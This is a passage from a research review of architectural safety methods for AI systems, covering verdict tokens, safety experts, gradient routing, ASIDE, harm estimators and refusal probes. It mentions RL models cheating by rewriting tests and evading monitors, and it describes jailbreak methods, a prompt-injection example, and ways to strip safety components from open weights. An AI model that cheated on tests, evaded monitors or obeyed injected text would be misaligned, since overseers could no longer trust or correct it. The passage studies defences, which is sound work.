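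The documents also gave limited help with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on examples of five of the clauses, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without earlier training on documents about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without examples of an AI following them. This is a particular problem for risk awareness because developers cannot demonstrate the right response to every hazard. However, real safety principles may generalise better than a made-up shipping charter, because the rest of a model's training data supports them too.

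Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw a similar gap when it adapted Model Spec Midtraining to Gemini 3 Flash. The first midtrained models were better at listing the traits described in the documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team worked on the method for weeks and encountered severe losses of capability along the way. Midtraining eventually improved results on most of the team's safety tests, while fine-tuning on chat examples improved results on all of them.

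One of the team's mistakes shows that training a model to behave well can fail if the model doesn't learn to recognise when the behaviour is needed. To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team wrote chat examples of it doing so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" According to the team, if nearly every example contains a situation that calls for a behaviour, the model can learn to always produce it. Documents about AIs that warn people could have the same effect. To teach a model *when* to warn, some of them would have to show an AI giving no warning because the situation is safe, such as one that sees a pan of cold water on an unlit stove and finds the salt without mentioning fire.

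## Safety components inside the network

Training documents affect what a model learns, but not where in the network that knowledge is stored. What the model learns about danger ends up in the same weights that handle grammar, tone and arithmetic. Engineers therefore can't isolate it for testing, and later training for some other purpose may change it.

Supporters of architectural changes would therefore give safety its own component, which engineers could inspect, test separately on thousands of requests, and freeze while training the rest of the model. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that deciding whether to refuse is essentially a yes-or-no classification. Ordinary safety training leaves this decision implicit, and other goals, such as a pleasant style, dilute it. Rathi and Radford make a related point about dangerous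 abilities, which are hard to remove afterwards because of how models are organised. The idea of a separate safety component is fairly new, and Shi, Shen and colleagues' survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) still listed safe architectures and "safety control modules" among future directions.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts, attention and an MLP. In attention, each token's position collects information from other positions, usually only earlier ones, and learned weights determine how much it takes from each. The MLP, a block of artificial neurons, then processes each position separately. A designer can add a token for attention to read, add or copy MLPs, or change the numbers that enter the first layer.

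### A token that carries a safety verdict

Li and Kim borrow an idea from BERT, an older model for classifying text, and put a special classification token at the start of the input. A small classifier uses the network's output at that token to label the text benign or malicious. They apply this method to Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023.

1. Train the base model further on Wikipedia, with labels from Llama3-Guard, a safety classifier. The new token can read all the others, but they can't read it, so it doesn't disturb the prediction of ordinary text.
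2. Fine-tune the model on 29,600 requests with answers, half of them malicious. The tokens of the answer can now read the verdict token.
3. While the model writes, recompute the verdict. As long as it is benign, the token looks only at the ten or so newest tokens.
4. If the verdict is malicious at the start, or turns malicious and stays that way for up to three steps, insert "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and let the model finish the sentence.

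The training loss is the usual language-modeling loss plus λ times the classification loss. In the Wikipedia stage, λ is 0.01, so the classification loss has little effect on the rest of the model's learning.

The table shows attack success rates for this model and three others built on the same base model. Meta trained the chat model on its own data, while the other models were all trained on Li and Kim's dataset.

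| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and preference training | Meta's chat model | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 92.7% | 12.1% | 39.6% | 0.4% |
| Automated search for odd text | 41% | 14% | 28% | 0% |
| Request nested in fiction | 38% | 0% | 36% | 2% |

The benefit is clearest with the forced opening, because the model keeps recomputing its verdict, which therefore doesn't depend on how the answer began. The method also worked on a Mistral chat model, which lost about one point on MMLU and 0.18 points out of 10 on a conversation test. Neither test measures over-refusal.

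The scoring may overstate how well the method works. GPT-4 checked only the answers that Llama3-Guard had already flagged. Llama3-Guard had also labelled the Wikipedia text, so both the verdict token and the test could miss the kinds of harmful answers it overlooks.

The only hazards the verdict token detects are harmful requests and text. It can be added after pretraining. Even the Wikipedia stage started from a base model that was already pretrained, and skipping that stage raised attack success only slightly.

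A dedicated token may not be necessary either. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that chat models already carry a strong safety signal at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Inserting those tokens midway through an answer brings the signal back, and the signal gets stronger as a harmful answer goes on. Some of Li and Kim's improvement may therefore come from checking repeatedly rather than from the new token.

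*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) uses an internal safety score to train the model rather than to interrupt it. A small "safety head" computes this score, p_z, from the model's last hidden state on a scale of 0 to 1, and a separate evaluator gives the written answer a score, p_y. The reward is 1 − |p_z − p_y|. If the answer scores 0.95 but the hidden state scores 0.30, the reward is 0.35, so training discourages answers that look safer than the reasoning behind them. But a model that scores 0 on both gets the full reward of 1, so developers also need to reward safe answers.

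### Safety experts

The probes in Cao and colleagues' study could distinguish harmful from harmless requests even in models that complied with most of the harmful ones. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to make the model's behaviour depend on that information.

The method trains a linear probe on every layer of a chat model and picks the three layers that best separate harmful from harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are layers 13, 17 and 18. It then adds three copies of the MLP to each of these layers, called "safety experts", and a router that scores the original and the copies for each token. The two with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is the average of their outputs, weighted by score. With scores of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the weights are 75% and 25%.

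Training has two stages. In the first, the router can't choose the original MLP, and the safety experts, which are copies of that MLP, train on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In the second, all the experts stay fixed, and only the router trains, on the same 1,000 requests and 915 harmless ones. The router has an extra loss of −log p_safety for a harmful request and −log p_general for a harmless one, where p_safety is the share of its score that goes to the safety experts and p_general is the share that goes to the original MLP. The router therefore learns to detect harmful requests, and its output directly changes the network's computation.

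| Model and test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | UpSafe°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks resisted | 65.2% | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests answered | 93.6% | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks resisted | 40.4% | 62.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless requests answered | 96.4% | 80.0% | 82.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning and UpSafe°C used the same safety data, so the comparison favours the architecture. Fine-tuning also lowered Llama's MMLU score by more than seven points, while UpSafe°C left it almost unchanged. The extra experts add about 20% to Llama's weights but only 7% to its computation, because most of them are idle at any moment.

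For Qwen, much of the gain in safety came with over-refusal. The measure of safety is also lenient, since an answer counts as safe unless the judge gives it the worst of five scores. To show that the router recognises harm, Sun and colleagues compared its choices on harmful requests and on MMLU exam questions. The two sets differ in much more than harmfulness, so a router that had only learned to recognise exam questions would also do well on this comparison.

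Sun and colleagues attach these experts to chat models that have already had safety training. Their results support using a separate component, but don't show whether building one in from pretraining would work.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts

Gradient routing is the only approach in this section that researchers have used from the start of pretraining. For each training example, a gradient specifies how to change every weight to improve the prediction. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to choose which weights each example may change. If text about viruses changes only a few reserved weights, most of what the model learns about viruses should end up in those weights, which the developer can delete.

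In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version and used it to try to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, then trained the model on Wikipedia, treating each article in one of three ways.

| Article | During prediction | Weights that change |
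|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | The reserved weights are set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All |

The second row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. The third row is for articles with uncertain labels, although here it covered 90% of the non-biology articles. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

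The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than deleting documents does, because a model trained on filtered data still learns from every document the filter missed. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The final model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

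In the Wikipedia model, knowledge of biology was also hard to restore. Fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text to return it to the level of an unfiltered model, as many as after strict filtering. After RMU, which removes knowledge from an already trained model, it took only 13 million. The method used on the Wikipedia model made training about 5% less efficient.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) scaled the idea to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP to each layer for every restricted subject. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Training text on virology always changed the virology module but changed the rest of the network only half the time. Since a developer can switch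 each of the four modules on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. For instance, a vetted biology laboratory could get a version with the virology module, while the public gets one without it.

Each version performed about as well as a model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict text on that subject equally well. When only half the training text had labels, the GRAM model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85. GRAM therefore removed more, but it still predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Some of that ability is probably general skill with language rather than knowledge of viruses. The gap between removed and retained subjects grew with model size, which is encouraging.

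Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation or erode it. Their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the attackers in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. No developer has reported pretraining a frontier-scale model with any of the safety components described here.

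GRAM limits a model's knowledge but does not detect hazards. Someone has to decide beforehand which documents are dangerous. The public version, like a filtered model, has too little knowledge of the hazards to warn anyone about them. The version with the module switched on has more, but nothing in its training teaches it to use that knowledge carefully.

Gradient routing can also confine unwanted behaviour to part of a network. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to cheat, for instance by rewriting the test that checks its code. If developers penalise the cheating that a monitor catches, the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward unchanged. When the monitor flags an attempt, training on it updates only a set of added neurons, which the researchers later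 delete. This nearly eliminated cheating in an 8-billion-parameter model, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, and a variant also worked in fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model. Because the neurons are added after pretraining and the monitor detects the cheating, the finished model cheats less but hasn't gained a way to recognise cheating.

### Separating instructions from data

An agent that reads email may find a line from a stranger such as "forward the user's passwords to this address". The agent should treat the line as part of the message and not obey it. Planting such lines is called prompt injection. Most models have to work out from context which text is an instruction, because a given word enters the network as the same vector wherever it came from.

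*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the vector that represents each data token. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Instruction tokens keep their original vectors. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, for example everything inside an email, so the email's text can't change its own label. The rotation adds no weights, and developers can add it to a finished base model, which then learns what the rotation means through ordinary fine-tuning.

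Zverev and colleagues compared three ways of showing a model which text is data. The first puts special markers around the data and explains them in the prompt. The second, ISE, adds a learned offset to each data vector. The third, ASIDE, applies a fixed rotation instead. The researchers fine-tuned six base models on the same 51,800 examples, none of which contained attacks. The table gives average success rates for injections hidden in data.

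| Test | Markers and prompt | Learned offset | Fixed rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| BIPIA, code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 51% | 36% |

The fixed rotation clearly beat the learned offset here, although both give the model the same information. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that this is because the rotation's signal lasts longer. A probe could perfectly separate instructions from data at the first layer with either method, but in later layers the offset lost most of its advantage over ordinary markers, while the rotation kept its advantage. The model also uses the signal, since it followed injected words almost twice as often when the researchers gave them the vectors used for instructions.

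The result is less clear when the user is the attacker. Across four such tests, the rotation lowered average attack success rates by about 9 points on two, by 3 on another, and not at all on the last. For Qwen3-8B, the learned offset did better on three of the four.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no signal of this kind can give a guarantee. Suppose a detector sees one activation and has to decide whether it came from a trusted instruction or from untrusted text. If both are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

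½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of activation have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. At 0.98, even a perfect detector is wrong 1% of the time. ASIDE brings the distance to 1 at the first layer, but attention then mixes instructions and data together. Pant and colleagues assume that the two overlap in later layers and do not prove it.

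They also argue that finite training can't cover every way of disguising a request, such as writing it in code. Training therefore can't guarantee that a model will handle every disguised request safely, but failures could still be rare. The argument doesn't apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block attention between the two, or leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

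ASIDE only makes a model less likely to obey instructions in text that the software has marked as data. It would help if an email told a household robot to put a box of tissues on a lit stove, but not if the robot's owner gave the same order, because the owner's order is a genuine instruction.

### A single point of failure

One objection to a dedicated safety component is that it gives an attacker a single target. UpSafe°C is especially easy to attack in this way. Its "safety temperature" lets developers adjust how much the model favours the safety experts, and at zero the model behaves as it did before they were added. Anyone who downloads the weights can set the temperature to zero. Similarly, someone running Li and Kim's model can remove the code that inserts the refusal.

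However, ordinary safety training has a similar weakness. Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that such training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. This safeguard is also concentrated, and it is harder to test because nobody chose where to put it. Designers can also spread a safety component across several experts. Sun and colleagues found that three safety experts per layer resisted jailbreaks better than one, though adding more than three helped little. The experts all learn from the same 1,000 requests, so they probably share some blind spots.

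The objection doesn't apply to GRAM in the same way, because its modules hold dangerous capabilities rather than safeguards. Deleting a module makes the model safer, and someone who downloads the model without it can't switch it back on. The developer still has to protect the complete version from theft.

Detectors are therefore most vulnerable in open-weight models. If a company runs the model itself, outsiders have to find an input that fools the detector. In Li and Kim's tests, an automated search for text that would produce a particular harmful reply failed every time. They think recomputing the verdict disrupts the search. An attacker who knew about the verdict token could search for text that also keeps the verdict benign, which would be a much harder test of the detector.

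## Separate harm estimators in the design of an agent

The detectors inside a language model, such as Li and Kim's verdict token, mostly judge text. A more radical proposal is to give an agent a separate component that predicts harm, which the agent would consult when choosing its actions. Before carrying a paper tablecloth past a lit burner, a household robot would use this component to estimate what might happen. This approach directly targets the fourth grade of risk awareness, acting on a hazard, because the estimate influences which action the agent chooses.

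### Intrinsic fear

An early version came from reinforcement learning. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied deep Q-networks, game-playing agents in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The agents kept repeating fatal mistakes. Once an agent learns to avoid a cliff, for example, its recent experience no longer includes cliffs, so the network loses what it learned about them and the agent starts falling again. A large penalty for falling doesn't help for long, because the network also loses what it learned about the penalty.

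The remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. Whenever the agent meets a catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of each. The Q-network then learns towards the target

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′),

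where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and λ sets the strength of the fear. Without the last term this is the ordinary target, leaving aside any discount on later rewards.

In one test, an agent on a hill earns more points the higher it stands, up to 1 per turn, but dies if it walks off the top. With λ = 40, a fear score of 0.1 lowers the value of a step uphill by 4 points. The ordinary agent first learned to stay safe, but later always walked uphill. Every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs.

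The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, fear models that flagged danger only five moves before a fall did badly because the agent could no longer recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore labelled the last 20 moves before a fall as dangerous.

The fear penalty raised scores in all three Atari games tested, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. It also reduced deaths in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* the agents died about as often as without it. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the *Seaquest* agents may have been trading lives for points. An agent may still take a risk if the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

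Fear need not reduce the agent's reward by much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, then fear lowers the average reward by at most λε. But the fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, so the method can't be used for a robot that has to learn in a real kitchen.

### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

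An agent that can predict the results of its actions could learn that an action would start a fire without taking that action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper written while he was at Meta, LeCun (2022) proposes an agent built around such predictions, which it uses to plan.

1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, s[0], from sensor data.
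2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would result, s[1] to s[T].
4. The cost module scores every state.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, repeating steps 3 and 4 as needed.
6. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result, and plans again.

The cost of a state has a fixed part and a trainable part:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

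Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic costs ICᵢ. LeCun's examples include being close to extreme heat, wielding dangerous tools, and seeing humans in pain. The TCⱼ belong to the critic, which learns from remembered states to predict later intrinsic costs. The critic can also represent the current task. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ. The cost of a plan is the sum of C(s[t]) over its predicted states.

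Suppose a robot is told to lay the table while a burner is lit. It considers two plans. The costs are invented and summed over each plan, and both weights are 1.

| Plan | Task cost | Fire cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the paper tablecloth past the flame | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Turn off the burner, then fetch the tablecloth | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The robot would choose the first plan if it considered only the task cost, because that plan is quicker. The fire cost makes it choose the second, even though reaching for the burner briefly brings it near the flame. The robot needs no rule about tablecloths as long as the world model predicts that paper will pass close to a flame.

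LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that learning can't make the agent's behaviour drift. LeCun (2024) said in a lecture that such systems should be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." An immutable cost, if it worked, would address the durability problem of both refusal training and safety text in pretraining, because later fine-tuning wouldn't change it.

The protection has gaps. The terms are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights. If it lowered the fire weight to 0.3, the first plan would have a cost of 3.8 and the second 4.3, and the robot would walk past the flame. LeCun also describes a faster mode, in which the agent practises a planned skill until a separate network can produce the actions directly. That mode chooses actions without the world model or the cost module, so the fire cost would not stop a robot that had learned to lay the table this way.

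### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a harm estimator, called Scientist AI, that is separate from the agent and intended to have no goals. It generates theories that explain its data and uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. One of its intended uses is as a guardrail for another AI. When the other AI proposes an action, Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

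Bengio and colleagues worry that an ordinary base model picks up human drives such as self-preservation from the text it learns to imitate. Their long-term plan therefore includes pretraining the Scientist AI from scratch on data that separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true". The data would record a claim on a web page only as something somebody wrote, and the model would have to estimate whether it is true.

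Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, refine the threshold. Their guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, and blocks the action if

log-odds(harm if it acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

*The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 30% chance that releasing its answer would cause harm. Suppose the chance is 2% if it withholds the answer, and α is 1. The log-odds of harm are −0.85 and −3.89, a difference of 3.04, so the system withholds the answer.

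The comparison with abstaining matters when the situation is already dangerous. Suppose an agent wants to send firefighters to a burning house. Someone will be hurt with probability 40% if they go and 70% if they don't. A simple rule against any action with more than a 10% chance of harm would keep the firefighters at the station. Under the new rule, the difference is −1.25, so the agent sends them.

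Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a predictor with hidden harmful goals:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is how much training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, and that C should be small, because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Nobody has measured either quantity. The theorem also leaves open whether the data contain enough information for an honest predictor to recognise a hazard, which the paper calls a "separate, credible question".

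### Working systems and proposals

LeCun's collaborators have built world models, but not the complete agent. LeCun's lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), list V-JEPA 2 and DINO-World from 2025 and LeWorldModel from 2026. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, and a version of it plans robot movements. The slides also show guardrail costs at every step of a plan, but as part of a long-term vision. AMI Labs, the company LeCun co-founded, likewise promises planning "subject to safety guardrails".

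*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), from two American universities and Toyota, is the most informative test of a guardrail cost in such a planner. It starts from LeWorldModel, which learns to predict an abstract representation of the next camera image and plans by moving towards the representation of a goal image. Nothing in its training concerns safety. The task was to park a simulated car, or a tractor with a trailer, without hitting anything, leaving the area, or folding the trailer against the tractor.

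One version added a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle and a large penalty for plans predicted to hit something, much like a guardrail cost. JEPA-Shield instead checks each plan against explicit physical limits:

1. One added model converts the world model's predictions into the vehicle's future positions, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image.
2. The researchers measured the position errors on 1,000 recorded drives and chose a safety margin that should cover the whole path 95% of the time.
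3. The planner keeps a step only if the vehicle, with that margin around it, stays within the limits and could still stop safely afterwards. Otherwise it falls back on a stopping plan that has already passed the check.

Each setting had 96 trials.

| Setting | Penalty: parked | Penalty: unsafe | JEPA-Shield: parked | JEPA-Shield: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
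| Tractor-trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

The two planners differ in more than the shield, so the table alone doesn't show what the shield contributed. A better comparison is JEPA-Shield with only the shield removed, which was unsafe in 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials. No failures in 288 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%, but the result suggests that a firm limit with a margin for error works much better than a penalty the planner can weigh against speed.

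Other groups are adding similar checks to world models. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) add explicit risk estimates to a world model and use it to rank proposed actions. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) propagate prediction errors through the whole plan.

Scientist AI is further from a working system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but doesn't give a finished algorithm, and its case for safety is mathematical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. In the short term, Bengio's group planned to adapt existing language models as guardrails. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to other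 companies' models. Such a tool would be useful, but if it runs on an ordinary language model, the arguments about a goalless predictor don't apply to it.

### Who decides what counts as harm

A harm estimator can detect only the harms that somebody specified. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's design could lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard problem in designing the intrinsic cost. For example, engineers might give a robot a cost for any human pain it perceives. If a cook burns a hand, the robot can lower that cost by fetching cold water, but it can also lower it by leaving the room so that it no longer perceives the pain.

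LeCun replies that an objective is much easier to write than a complete set of behaviours and works better in unexpected situations. This is persuasive for heat and collisions, and JEPA-Shield needed only three kinds of violation, but it is less persuasive for deception or unfairness, which no sensor measures.

Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that nobody can write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. They propose considering several interpretations of a rule instead. Suppose a robot proposes to leave the kitchen while oil heats on the stove, and the rule is not to endanger anyone. The chance of a violation might be 1% if the rule covers only immediate injury, but 20% if it also covers a fire ten minutes later. A guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks the action because the second reading is plausible. The drawback is over-refusal, since each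 additional plausible reading can only add to the actions the guardrail blocks. Someone also still has to write the rule, and LawZero's guardrail estimates the chance of outcomes that its designers "have marked as harmful".

### Errors in the world model

An agent with a perfect definition of harm can still misjudge an action if it wrongly predicts the result. In tests of LeWorldModel's original planner, the success rate was at least 96.9% when the goal was about a metre away, but no more than 33.3% at 2.4 metres and 20.8% at 4 metres. The longer tests used different routes, so distance may not be the only cause, but the drop is consistent with errors building up as the model predicts further ahead.

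LeCun's preferred world models carry a further risk because they predict abstract representations, which are designed to leave out irrelevant and unpredictable details. The first wisp of smoke from a pan might be one of the details left out, and a cost computed from the representation could not then respond to it.

The usual remedy is to measure the errors and leave a margin for them, as JEPA-Shield does. Removing the margin but keeping the shield brought back some unsafe episodes in the two simpler settings. However, the margin covers only errors in the vehicle's predicted motion, not mistakes about where the obstacles are. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still, which isn't true of people and pets in a kitchen.

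### Plans that exploit the estimator's mistakes

A planner makes a harm estimator's rare errors more dangerous because it searches for plans that score well. Suppose the estimator wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans, and the planner considers 300 dangerous plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the dangerous plans are also faster, the planner will tend to choose one that got through. JEPA-Shield considers 3,840 candidates in each tractor-trailer planning cycle and acknowledges that its 95% guarantee doesn't hold for all of them at once. The guarantee applies to the chosen plan only under the further assumption that this plan resembles the recorded drives.

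LeCun's planner may be even more vulnerable because it can follow the gradient of its cost function to find plans with a lower cost. Attackers use the same technique to find inputs that fool a classifier.

Firm limits prevent an agent from accepting a correctly estimated danger in exchange for enough reward, as the *Seaquest* agents may have done, but the limits don't help when the estimate is wrong. Bengio and colleagues would also reject any request whose premises are extremely improbable, since estimates are least reliable there. A separate estimator also gives some protection, because the agent can't train it to be lenient. But an agent that can query the estimator many times can still search for an action that the estimator misjudges, so a developer would have to limit or monitor those queries.

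### Awareness or supervision

A separate estimator may only supervise an agent that is itself unaware of risk. LawZero acknowledges that its predictor can tell whether an action probably violates a moral principle but doesn't care about the principle. The agent it guards may not understand the danger either. One reply is that risk awareness can belong to the whole system, just as a person's caution doesn't have to be in the hand that reaches for the stove. That is enough for someone who only wants to prevent harm, as long as the estimator and the agent stay connected.

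The designs differ in how the agent behaves without its estimator. If a developer disconnects a Scientist AI guardrail, the agent proposes the same actions as before, and nothing blocks them. Without the intrinsic cost, LeCun's planner still pursues its task but no longer accounts for the fire. Lipton's design is the simplest of the three and the only one in which the agent itself acquires caution. The fear model changes the agent's Q-values during training, so the finished agent can act on them alone.

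The designs also differ in how they can respond to a danger the agent didn't create. If a pan of oil is already overheating, a robot that does nothing has an excess risk of zero under Bengio's rule, because doing nothing is the baseline. The guardrail would allow the robot to turn off the burner but would never prompt it to. LeCun's planner compares all its options, including doing nothing, so a predicted fire counts against doing nothing and gives the robot a reason to turn off the burner without being asked.

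## The view that ordinary pretraining already produces risk awareness

Some researchers think models have already learned what is dangerous from web-scale text, and that developers mainly need to make that knowledge affect what models do. To predict the next word of an accident report, a medicine leaflet or a news story about a poisoning, a model has to learn a good deal about what hurts people. The proposals covered so far, by contrast, all add something, such as rewritten documents, hazard labels or a separate estimator of harm.

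Song, Xie and Yin (2026) hold a strong version of this view in *AISA*. They criticise the habit of treating safety as an add-on and hypothesise that pretraining gives models a safety awareness that stays intact even when their outputs are harmful.

### Recognising harm without refusing

If ordinary pretraining already produces risk awareness, a model that answers a harmful request should often still represent the request as harmful. Early work didn't separate recognizing harm from refusing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding the resulting "refusal direction" to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness.

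Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the marker tokens that the software adds to start the assistant's turn. The model has read the whole request by both points. At the request's last token, activations clustered by harmfulness, and those for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for requests it refused. At the last marker token, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, and those for the same harmful requests resembled those for harmless ones.

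To test whether these patterns affect the model's judgement, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering it along the harmfulness direction, taken from the request's last token, changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

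A reader of the team's LessWrong post questioned whether the refusal direction produces refusal, since a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallower level, by making the model output the words it uses to refuse. That possibility makes the second result weaker evidence about the model's judgement, because "No" could be one of those words. The first result doesn't have this problem, because making a model output refusal words wouldn't make it say "Certainly".

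*HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families. Cao and colleagues measured how benign fine-tuning affects each signal. In the fine-tuned models whose refusals had weakened, probes from the original model missed at most 3% of harmful requests at the request's last token, but a median of 39% at the last marker. The representations of requests that a model complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless side, and only at the marker. The weak point is the step from recognising harm to refusing, so a developer could misread a rise in compliance as a loss of the ability to recognise harm.

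### AISA

AISA tries to repair that step without changing the model's weights. Song and colleagues trained linear probes at 15 places in every layer of an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for helpfulness without safety examples. Almost every place carried some signal. The strongest signal came from individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, although the average head carried a weaker signal than any other place. As the model read a harmful prompt, the predictions from the heads' outputs fluctuated, then converged at the last marker before the answer.

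The finished method works as follows.

1. Choose the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate on validation data.
2. At the last marker, average the 16 probes' probabilities that the prompt is harmful. This gives a score q.
3. If q is at most 0.4, let the model answer normally.
4. If q is between 0.4 and 0.85, raise the probability of the words in a standard refusal, by more as q rises.
5. If q is 0.85 or higher, force the refusal.

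With Llama-2-13B as the source of the signal, q classified an average of 92.05% of prompts correctly across 13 test sets, compared with 92.00% for GPT-5-mini. Five of those sets overlap with the probes' training data, which favours AISA, but the two also tie on the other eight, at 94.0%. Judges rated an uncensored Mistral model's replies to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, at 3.07 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. AISA reduced this to 1.05 and barely changed the model's scores on general tests.

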